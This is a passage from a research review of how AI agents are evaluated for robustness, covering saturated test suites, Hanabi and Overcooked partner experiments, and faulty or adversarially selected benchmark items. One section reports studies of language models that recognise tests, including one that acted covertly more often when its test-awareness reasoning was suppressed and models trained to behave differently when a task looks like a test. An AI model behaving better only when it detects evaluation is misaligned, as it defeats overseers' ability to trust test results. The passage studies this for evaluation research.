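A search program may find situations that would never occur. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by drawing every starting position from a fixed range, but somebody had to choose the range. In Overcooked, players can watch a recording of the partner and say whether they or anyone they know would play like that. It helps if the judges belong to the group in question. In the AdaTest study of toxic comments, people wrote political statements they would consider appropriate to post. Other raters confirmed these about twice as often when the writers expressed their own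 politics as when they played the part of the other side.

Someone also has to decide whether the agent's response was wrong. When two cooks block each other in a corridor, the score doesn't show which one is at fault. The second version of Lauffer and colleagues' search partly solves this, because if another agent does well with the same partner, the tested agent could have done better. It doesn't help if every available agent has the same weakness, or if the tested agent delivers the soup but behaves in a way a person would find maddening.

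People are a weak safeguard if they simply accept the machine's verdict. In the shopping study, the detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, although only 51 messages had produced the failure they were meant to cause. The testers chose the same type of failure as the detector in 264 of the 275, and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. Evaluators can reduce this deference by asking for the person's verdict before showing the machine's, and by mixing in recordings with a known answer.

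Careful checking can become the main expense. Suppose a search produces 1,000 suspected failures overnight, and two people each spend a minute checking every one. That is about 33 hours of work, or about $1,000 at $30 an hour. If 500 of the failures are real, each costs $2 to confirm, but if only 50 are real, each costs $20. An evaluator who reports a time to failure for such a search should count the reviewers' hours too.

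The remaining decision is how much each failure matters. Yu and colleagues had two experts rate the severity of every finding, with a third to settle disagreements, and gave eight points to the most serious findings and one point to the least serious. Park and colleagues also left this decision to people. Besides a list of failures, the four industry practitioners they interviewed wanted to know how much of the agent's behaviour the testers had covered and whether the same messages would still cause a failure after a fix. In a kitchen game, a program that checks only for freezing would count a five-second freeze and a freeze that lasts the rest of the game as one failure each, although most players would forgive the five-second freeze.

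## Does a high score carry over to situations outside the suite?

All five proposals for what to do after saturation assume that an agent with a near-perfect score still has failures worth looking for. If high scores carried over to situations outside the suite, most of the extra human effort would achieve very little. Whether they carry over seems to depend on what changes: the wording of a task, its subject matter, the agent's partner, or whether somebody is trying to make the agent fail.

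### The same task in different words

The argument for carry-over is that different models tend to learn tasks in much the same order, which suggests that some tasks are easier than others. A model that has mastered an easy task should then manage it however someone presents it. On this view, models become robust automatically as their scores approach the ceiling.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested this idea on nine language models and six sets of questions. In the easiest set, models judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The hardest, GPQA, consisted of graduate-level science questions. The researchers took 100 questions from each set and gave every model 24 versions of each. The versions combined two prompt wordings, two or four worked examples, three levels of noise (none, an odd character in place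 of every space, or random text before and after the prompt) and two settings for how random the model's output is.

They count a question as robust only if the model gives the same answer to all 24 versions, and a model's robustness score is the share of questions that pass. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this score, and each extra 10 points of accuracy went with about 10.5 extra points of robustness. On the film reviews, all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave 24 identical answers for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would give 24 identical answers for only 48% of the reviews (0.97²⁴).

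Average accuracy barely depended on the version either. The wording, the number of examples, the noise and the randomness setting each explained 0.5% or less of the variation in whether answers were right. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the type of noise explained only about 0.1% of the variation, but that works out to a gap of 3 or 4 points in accuracy between the best and worst types. Testing these models on a single version would still have given an accuracy close to their average on the others.

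Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are "reliable and ready for real-world deployment" on the easier tasks of the past, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. The results support this for average scores but not for individual failures. Each model changed its answer at least once on 6% to 19% of the film reviews. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

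The 92.4% figure also overstates the link. The researchers averaged accuracy over the same 24 versions they used to measure robustness, so a model with perfect accuracy would automatically have perfect robustness. Much of the variation also comes from differences between easy and hard question sets, and those differences don't help anyone choose between two models that both do well on the same set.

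As a further check, the researchers used published results from a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how much a model's score on each question varies. On one set of questions, the better models were clearly more robust. On another, about company finances, the model with the highest robustness score had 4% accuracy. A model that nearly always fails gets consistent scores, so this measure rates it as robust. A customer-service agent that did nothing would look robust on τ-bench for the same reason.

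Moving an irrelevant onion one tile along the counter is the nearest equivalent in Overcooked to rewording a question. If cooking agents behave like these language models, an agent that passes nearly every original test should also pass most variants of this kind, and paying people to write hundreds more would be poor value. But the study covered only questions with a fixed set of answers, and its changes were not chosen to target a particular model's weaknesses.

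### New subject matter

New tasks of the same general kind are a bigger change, and the evidence on them is thinner but fairly encouraging. Agents that did well on CORE-Bench also solved at least 16 of 19 tasks from mostly new fields. In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues' agent outscored its rivals in two kitchens it had never trained in. However, an agent with near-perfect scores on both sets of CORE-Bench tasks still needed help in about a quarter of its sessions with newly chosen papers.

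### Hanabi and its hints

Agents have more trouble with a change of partner, and the clearest evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players build a pile for each of five colours, playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for every card on the piles, up to 25.

On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A hint uses one of eight tokens and identifies every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. Playing a card that doesn't fit any pile loses one of three lives.

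Players don't get enough hints to describe every card, so experienced players agree in advance that a hint means more than its literal content. One set of agreements, the H-group conventions, defines a player's *chop* as the oldest card that no hint has touched, which the player will normally discard next. A hint that picks out the chop can mean "keep this card", while a hint about a different card usually means "play it".

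Suppose the red, green and blue piles have reached 3, the yellow pile has reached 4 and the purple pile has reached 2. Alice points out a single 4 in Bob's hand, and it isn't his chop. If Bob knows the conventions, he concludes that the card is a red, green or blue 4 and plays it. If he takes the hint literally, he knows only that the card is a 4. It could be a yellow 4, which is now useless, or a purple 4, which he can't play yet, so he may well hold on to it.

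*Off-belief learning* (OBL) is meant to stop self-play agents from developing private codes. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had followed a fixed reference policy. High-entropy training discourages arbitrary codes by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices fairly random while it learns.

Chirra and colleagues compared these methods with programs written by language models, as in their Overcooked V2 experiments. They paired each agent with a copy of itself, with agents from other runs of the same method, with the AH2AC2 bots, which imitate human play, and with Will-Hanabi, a hobbyist-built bot that follows the basic H-group conventions. The last two rows describe agents that had help from the written conventions.

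| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL (level 4) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

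The OBL agents lost less than half a point when they switched from their own copies to agents from other runs, but more than 18 points when they switched to the Will-Hanabi bot. The bot isn't a weak player, since it scores 21.05 with its own copy. Claude Fable 5.1's programs did much better with the bot than OBL did, and they nearly matched the bot's score with itself once the model had read the conventions.

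The last row comes from a hybrid method. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play but added a penalty for disagreeing with the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the conventions:

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × disagreement with the program

The network kept the high self-play score of the conventional methods and also had the best scores with both kinds of bot.

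### Cross-play as a robustness score

Agents with similar cross-play scores between runs can differ widely in how well they play with an unfamiliar partner, though researchers often treat cross-play as evidence that an agent can work with strangers. In Hanabi, the high-entropy agents scored 24.43 in cross-play and the hybrid agents scored 24.14. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the high-entropy agents scored 4.41 and the hybrid agents 21.97. An evaluator with only the cross-play scores would have slightly preferred the high-entropy agents.

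Raising the cross-play score didn't help much with partners outside the suite either. High-entropy training raised cross-play by almost nine points over ordinary self-play, but it raised the score with Will-Hanabi by less than half a point. With the AH2AC2 bots, the high-entropy agents did slightly worse than the ordinary ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

Chirra and colleagues describe good cross-play between runs as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers, which fits these results. But Will-Hanabi is an unusually demanding partner. It plays as if the other player knows its conventions, and the OBL agents had no way of learning them. A person who noticed that a partner didn't follow the conventions would probably start giving more literal hints. With the AH2AC2 bots, the same OBL agents scored a respectable 19.70. The researchers also score a game as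 zero if the players lose all three lives, so an average of 5 could come from a pair that scores 20 in a quarter of its games and loses all its lives in the rest.

The language models also had an advantage because their training data evidently covered the conventions. When Chirra and colleagues asked four models to explain the conventions, the models scored 83% to 89%. They scored only 42% to 75% when applying them to examples, and their programs didn't always use this knowledge. One advanced move, the *finesse*, uses a single hint to get two players to play cards in turn. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs began a finesse in 0.35% of the cases where one was possible. When the model was given the written conventions, its programs did so in 43% of cases.

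Much of the failure with Will-Hanabi was therefore due to missing information, which people could supply by writing down their conventions. Written conventions helped only capable models. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given them, its programs' self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54. The conventions also did not clearly help with other partners. Claude Fable 5.1's score with the AH2AC2 bots went from 19.34 to 18.17, a change within the margin of error.

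These results are also a reason for caution about the high cross-play scores in Overcooked V2, including those between programs written by different models. Scores could still be very different with partners that have other habits, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

### Capable models do what the score rewards

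If greater ability were enough to make models robust, more capable models should have smaller gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores, whatever their instructions. Chirra and colleagues tested this on the six Overcooked V2 layouts. They told models to write programs that would either score well with independently written partners or maximise the score with a copy of themselves.

More capable models had higher cross-play scores under the first instruction. Under the second, they had higher self-play scores but also a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at finding specialised strategies that work only when the partner is a copy. Weaker models could write programs whose self-play scores exceeded the stronger models' cross-play scores, so a good self-play score doesn't require an especially capable model.

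The two conditions differed in how the final version was chosen, as well as in the instruction. The researchers picked the version with the highest self-play score when the goal was self-play, but the model made the final choice when the goal was to work with strangers. Some of the larger gap may come from selecting by score. But developers also tend to keep whichever version scores best, so combining the self-play goal with that selection is realistic.

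The experiment suggests that an agent's ability makes robustness possible but doesn't guarantee it. A developer who trains a strong agent to maximise its score on a fixed suite may get an agent that has learned the suite's peculiarities very well. A developer who asks for robustness and chooses between versions on that basis is more likely to get it.

Claude Fable 5.1's notes on one layout show how a model can look for weaknesses that its self-play score doesn't reveal. The model wrote several alternative partners and found that some couldn't read its program's signal, a pair of markers on the counters. It revised the program to change its signal when the partner seemed confused. The revised program scored 180 in all 1,024 evaluation games with a copy of itself, but it still couldn't work with a partner that signalled by the number of markers.

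### Deliberate opposition

Scores carry over least reliably when somebody is trying to make the agent fail, partly because an opponent needs only one attempt that works. When an opponent can choose among 24 versions of a film review, the strict agreement score of 81% to 94% is a better guide than the model's 97% accuracy. A real opponent isn't limited to 24 versions and can learn from each failed attempt.

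Human searches for failures suggest that a high score on a fixed test may not carry over to situations outside it. Redwood Research's two story filters scored the same on a fixed test but performed differently against human testers, and people in a 2025 competition found failures that fixed tests had missed.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel provide some indirect evidence from computer vision. They measured how closely 144 image models resembled human vision and how well the models resisted AutoAttack, a program that searches for tiny changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. Average resemblance to human vision was only weakly related to resistance. This doesn't directly test whether a high score carries over, because resembling human vision is different from scoring well on a task. But it is a reason to doubt that a generally desirable quality in a model will also protect it from attack.

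### When the model notices the test

A language model may also be able to distinguish testing from use after release. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a high score may not carry over to ordinary use, even in situations that closely match the suite. This concern applies mainly to agents built on language models, because a cooking agent trained from scratch has no concept of a test.

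*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compared how often Qwen3-32B complied when its written reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. The kind of test a model thinks it is taking therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it notices a test. But this is a correlation, and the model might refuse requests that look like tests of its boundaries even if it didn't think it was being tested.

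Experiments that change a model's reasoning about being tested show more directly whether that reasoning affects its behavior, but their results conflict. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they added it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such reasoning had small effects at most.

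The second result may understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of note to their code more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The models still added the note more often when a task looked like a test, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the experiment shows that hidden recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

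Robustness suites may be especially easy to recognise as tests because their situations are deliberately unusual. An agent that handles customer bookings might reasonably suspect a test if three rare faults occur in one conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, so evaluators can't assume the problem will stay small.

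### A study that would settle the matter

None of these studies tests the same group of agents on both a saturated robustness suite and all the other kinds of situation. Such a study would be easy to run in Overcooked. An evaluator could collect 20 cooking agents built by different methods, with ten of the agents passing at least 95% of the tests from 2021. People who had seen neither the agents nor their results would then prepare the new situations.

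Each agent would face variants of the old tests with objects moved, new kitchens, human partners in staged situations, and testers trying to make it fail. With 20 agents, a correlation of 0.9 between the suite score and one of these results would have a 95% range of about 0.76 to 0.96, which is narrow enough to tell a strong relationship from a weak one.

The ten agents near the ceiling matter more than the overall correlation, because a suite can still separate poor agents from good ones when it no longer separates the good ones from each other. If all ten also handled at least 90% of the staged situations with human partners, there would be little reason to spend more on testing them with ordinary players. If their results ranged from 50% to 95%, the suite score would be a poor basis for deciding which to release.

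With 200 staged situations per agent, the margin of error around a success rate of 90% would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if the same people played several times. Testing the ten best agents would take 2,000 short games, and the players would cost about $3,700 at the $1.83 per game that Zhang and colleagues paid.

The evaluator should also record each agent's average reward and cross-play score to find out which measure best predicts success with people. The 2021 experiment did not settle this question. For agents built on language models, the study would also need to compare its results with the failures that users run into after release. Only a company with a released agent and records of its use could supply that information.

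## Do tests chosen because agents fail them measure robustness fairly?

When people or automated searches look for an agent's failures, they keep the situations it got wrong and discard the rest. This gives developers problems to fix, but it distorts measurement. A disproportionate share of the tests kept are faulty. The others reflect the weaknesses of the agent the search targeted, so they may underrate that agent and overrate others. Repeating the process may also eventually stop improving the agents.

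### Faulty tests among the failures

Suppose a suite has 1,000 items and 20 of them have the wrong answer in the key, so a correct response to those items counts as a failure. An agent that fails 40% of the 980 valid items has 392 genuine failures, and the 20 faulty items make up about 5% of its recorded failures. An agent that fails 3% of the valid items has about 29 genuine failures, and those 20 items make up about 40% of its recorded failures.

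If *d* is the share of items that are faulty and *f* is the agent's failure rate on valid ones, then:

faulty share of failures = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*)

The last column of the table assumes that human checkers remove nine in ten of the faulty items and no valid ones.

| Failure rate on valid items | Genuine failures | Faulty items | Faulty share | Faulty share after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
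| 40% | 392 | 20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 98 | 20 | 17% | 2% |
| 3% | 29 | 20 | 40% | 6% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 67% | 17% |

Without checking for faulty items, the weakest agent's measured failure rate hardly changes, at 41% instead of 40%, but the strongest agent's triples, to 3% instead of 1%. Faulty items also make progress look smaller. An agent whose true failure rate falls from 3% to 1% has cut its failures by two-thirds, but without checking, its measured rate falls only from 4.9% to 3.0%.

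Findings from a sample of failures are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder reported this as 59.4% of the whole benchmark, but the audit found such tests in about 16% of all tasks (0.276 × 0.594). Faulty tests are probably less common among the tasks that models usually solve.

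Models still fail some questions after the faulty ones are removed. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of which researchers had largely stopped using because models scored so well. On most of them, more than half of the models' failures came from errors or ambiguities in the benchmark. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model got everything right. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what got full of ink. Most of the leading models tested, as of January 2025, failed to answer that it was the coffee. Researchers who attributed all the remaining errors to noise would have missed such failures.

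### An exam built from questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be too hard for the leading models of the time. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research. The audit found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 questions.

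Ríos blames the rule for selecting questions, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Selection raises the error rate much less when models also fail many of the valid questions. If models had failed half of the valid candidates, selection could at most have doubled the error rate, so a final rate of 18% would have required wrong answers in nearly 10% of the candidates. Hasty reviewing also seems to have contributed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

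The most thorough repair was by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. Experts checked every question and official answer, and language models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check. The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and other experts chose the final version, which repaired another 1,143. The remaining 689 are still uncertain. The 73% of questions not accepted unchanged did not necessarily have wrong answers, because a question could also fail for serious ambiguity, and some of the uncertain ones may be fine. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

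### Tests that suit one agent's weaknesses

Choosing tests because one agent failed them can be unfair to that agent, even if none of the tests are faulty. Suppose two cooking agents each fail 100 of the same 1,000 tests, including 20 that both fail. If an evaluator keeps only the tests that the first agent failed, the first agent scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Keeping only the second agent's failures reverses the scores, although both agents passed 90% of the full set.

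Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing tests because a current model fails them gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can top the ranking by making fewer mistakes than the model used to select the tests, or by making different ones, since the tests that would expose its mistakes aren't in the suite. The selection can also remove all tests of skills the original model had mastered, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal if a later model lacked them. Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting items current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

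Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary, the model used to filter out easy questions, matters. They filtered four sets of language questions with a program called AFLite. They first trained the adversary briefly on the task, then trained many small classifiers on its internal representation of the questions. AFLite removed any question that enough of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this until there were few easy questions left to remove. Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models as the adversary, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 on the questions that remained.

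Filtering with a stronger adversary generally made the questions harder for every model. On MNLI, the standard inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Almost every model fell several places, and none rose, when ranked on questions filtered with its own base version.

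Phang and colleagues suggest that chance could explain some of the reshuffling, since a few lucky answers can change the order when every model is close to guessing. Chance wouldn't explain why the adversary's own rank consistently fell. They found signs of the same penalty in Adversarial NLI, where people wrote the items. In the last two rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, but the one the writers had tried to fool scored clearly worse. They drew no firm conclusion about tests written by people because they had only two adversaries to examine there.

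### Newer evidence on unfair rankings

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks that use a panel of models to remove easy questions. Suppose a panel has four members, and the benchmark keeps a question if fewer than two of them answer it correctly. A member's answer affects whether a question is kept only when exactly one of the other three is right. The benchmark then removes the question if the member is right and keeps it if the member is wrong, so taking part can never raise the member's score on the answers used to filter the questions.

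The penalty is much smaller on larger panels. On a set of programming tasks, a model lost 4.1 points on average from being on a panel of eight, but only 0.4 points from being on a panel of 96. On the MMLU exam questions, it lost 6.5 points on a panel of eight and 1.0 on a panel of 64.

Changing the tests a little reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. When Li selected programming tasks using an eight-model panel's answers in one prompt format and scored the same models in another, they still lost 1.2 points. If four of the eight came from one family, other models in that family lost about 0.7 points relative to comparable models, even though they weren't on the panel. A developer could therefore be at a slight disadvantage because the evaluators had used an older version of its agent to select the tests.

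Li also examined a released benchmark, MMLU-Pro, whose makers removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models or their descendants. Li ranked 75 models on the remaining questions and again on all the questions. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. But most of these changes were among models that scored close to chance. Among 35 models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random selections.

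When Li added models descended from the panel's members, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance, and in all 36 the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. This is good evidence that selection penalises the models involved and their relatives, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that it changes how other models rank. Many of the models in this part of the study are old, and later human review of MMLU-Pro also affected which questions survived, so the results can't isolate the effect of the panel.

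Those panels pooled the votes of several models, whereas a search for failures usually targets one agent. A search program can also alter a situation until that agent fails. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky and Gureeva, 2025) showed that small, meaning-preserving edits to MMLU questions could lower one language model's score much more than others' and change the ranking. In Overcooked, a search against an agent that always walks clockwise will collect partners who walk anticlockwise. An agent that always walks anticlockwise would pass all of those tests despite being no more flexible.

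Selection can also favour the models used to do it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for medical safety, kept harmful questions only if at least two of five model families refused to answer them, which gave those families an advantage. To check for this, it compares a model used in the selection with other members of its family. This is a better check than comparing the five families with the rest, because some families may be safer regardless of the selection.

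### Whether repeated rounds keep helping

The proof by Shirali and colleagues that retraining on each round's failures can stall after three rounds depends on several assumptions, most of them generous:

- Developers always succeed in training a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current mixture of data.
- People can find every kind of mistake the model makes, in proportion to how often it occurs.
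- There is a perfect solution to the task, and there is no shortage of data.
- The final answer comes from a vote among the models from all the rounds.

If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough to make the vote always right, because no two models would make the same mistake and at least two of the three would be right on every item. If ε is above zero, a later model can forget what an earlier one learned. On some tasks, the vote can then still be wrong on at least ε²/8 of items, however many rounds the developers run and however they weight the data. If ε is 5%, that minimum is about 0.03%.

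Shirali and colleagues also describe a layered design that can reduce error further. Developers run three rounds and combine the resulting models by a vote. People then look for the combined model's mistakes, which go into the starting data for another three rounds. Once there are three combined models, developers combine those by a vote too. The error is then on the order of ε³ instead of ε², and in the worst case it is at least ε³/2, or about 0.006% when ε is 5%. But this takes nine rounds of human work that have to happen in sequence, and each extra layer would triple that number.

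Shirali and colleagues simulated the rounds on a set of images and a set of language inference questions to see how often progress stalls in practice. They used only items that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error still levelled off above zero in both cases, and on the images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. A program gave more weight to the items the models had got wrong, with no people involved, and the models were deliberately small.

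Wallace and colleagues got better results from 20 rounds with real writers. Their best model, trained on the items aimed at the updated model, was right on 84.4% of the expert-written test, compared with 93.2% for people. This doesn't contradict the proof, because an error rate of nearly 16% is far enough above the theoretical floor to leave later rounds plenty of room for improvement.

The experiment is also somewhat reassuring about items aimed at a single model. Wallace and colleagues used the same items to train a newer model that the writers had never tried to fool. It scored 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when trained on items written without a model to fool. However, each adversarial item cost about twice as much, and none of the three ways of collecting items made the models noticeably better on two outside tests. The benefits seem mostly limited to the ten passages the writers used.

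Both studies are mainly about training better models, so they don't directly show whether the scores are fair, but they do affect how evaluators should interpret them. If an agent can forget how to handle old failures, a good result in the latest round may hide a relapse, so evaluators need to keep running the earlier tests. Mislabelled items are a more serious problem. Shirali and colleagues proved that if the share of randomly labelled items exceeds ε, those items can come to make up a substantial part of the collected data. Training on that data could then make the agent worse at ordinary situations.

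### Hardt's view of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, one of Shirali's co-authors, has since written a book on benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* presents the more positive side of his argument, which is that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even though absolute scores don't. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

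This makes the results on filtered tests more worrying. If rankings are the most dependable thing a benchmark produces, evaluators should be reluctant to select items in a way that disturbs them. But a robustness suite also has to measure how often an agent will fail, because people need to know that when deciding whether to release it. According to Hardt, absolute numbers like this failure rate carry over worst.

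### How well the proposed remedies work

Evaluators have four main ways to limit these distortions, and none of them deals with all three.

| Remedy | Faulty items | Unfairness to one agent | Rounds that stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select against several agents | Can make them much more common | Reduces it | Little direct evidence |
| Have other people check each item | Removes most of them | No effect | Slows the build-up of bad labels |
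| Keep a random comparison sample | Keeps them as rare as in the original pool | Reveals it | Shows whether the agent is still improving |
| Report frequency and severity separately | No effect | Shows how much the weakness matters | Helps decide when to stop |

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, and Li's results support this, since larger panels reduced each member's penalty. The share of faulty items depends on how the evaluator combines the agents' results. In the example with 20 faulty items, suppose three agents each fail 10% of the valid items independently. Keeping items that at least one agent fails leaves about 266 valid items, so 7% of the set is faulty. Keeping only items that all three fail leaves about one valid item and all 20 faulty ones. Real agents share many weaknesses, so the second result would be less extreme, but an item that every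 good agent fails may still well be faulty. It is fairest to select the items with one group of agents and use those items to compare other agents that are not closely related to the first group.

*Human checking* is the only remedy that removes faulty items, but the checkers need enough time and knowledge. Vendrow and colleagues saved work by reviewing only questions that at least one of several models got wrong. They acknowledge that this misses a bad question if every model gives the official answer. Checking only failures also biases the score upwards, since it can turn failures into passes but never the reverse, so an evaluator should also check a random sample of passes. Statistics can help decide where to look first, for example by flagging questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that some errors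 found in this kind of search had been copied from older benchmarks, whose answers people had treated as settled.

People can disagree about an item that isn't faulty. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries selected more questions on which people disagreed, but they couldn't tell whether those questions were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult. Kelly and colleagues reviewed 248 wrong human answers to their simple questions and attributed 244 to mistakes by the people answering. They dropped questions that too many people got wrong, which is cautious but may have made the test harder for models, because models tended to do well in the categories people found difficult. For a cooking test, it would be better for the checkers to watch a recording and discuss it before they discard the test.

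An evaluator can draw a few hundred kitchens at random from a generator and run every agent on them, as well as on the tests found by searching for failures. If one agent beats another on the random kitchens but does worse than it on tests built from its own failures, those tests are probably unfair to it. The random sample also covers skills that the search skipped because the target agent had mastered them. However, it will contain few rare failures, and comparing agents takes more items as they improve. By the usual formula for independent items, distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about 12 times as many items as distinguishing 80% from 81%. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at two orders of magnitude.

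They also suggest combining ordinary tests with occasional competitions in which people try to find valid failures in each of several systems. The evaluator would then compare how hard the failures were to find, instead of running every system on tests aimed at one of them. This avoids much of the unfairness and is close to measuring each agent's time to failure.

How hard a failure is to find is a poor guide to how often it will happen or how much harm it will do. Suppose experienced testers take 40 hours to discover that a cooking agent stops working when its partner keeps putting onions on the floor space beside the pot, because none of them plays that way. If beginners do so in one game in 200 and the pair then loses 200 points, the failure loses them an average of one point per game. The testers may also find within ten minutes that the agent pauses for five seconds when every counter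 is full. That might happen in one game in 100,000 and lose no points. Anyone who ranked the failures by how easily testers found them would fix the pause first.
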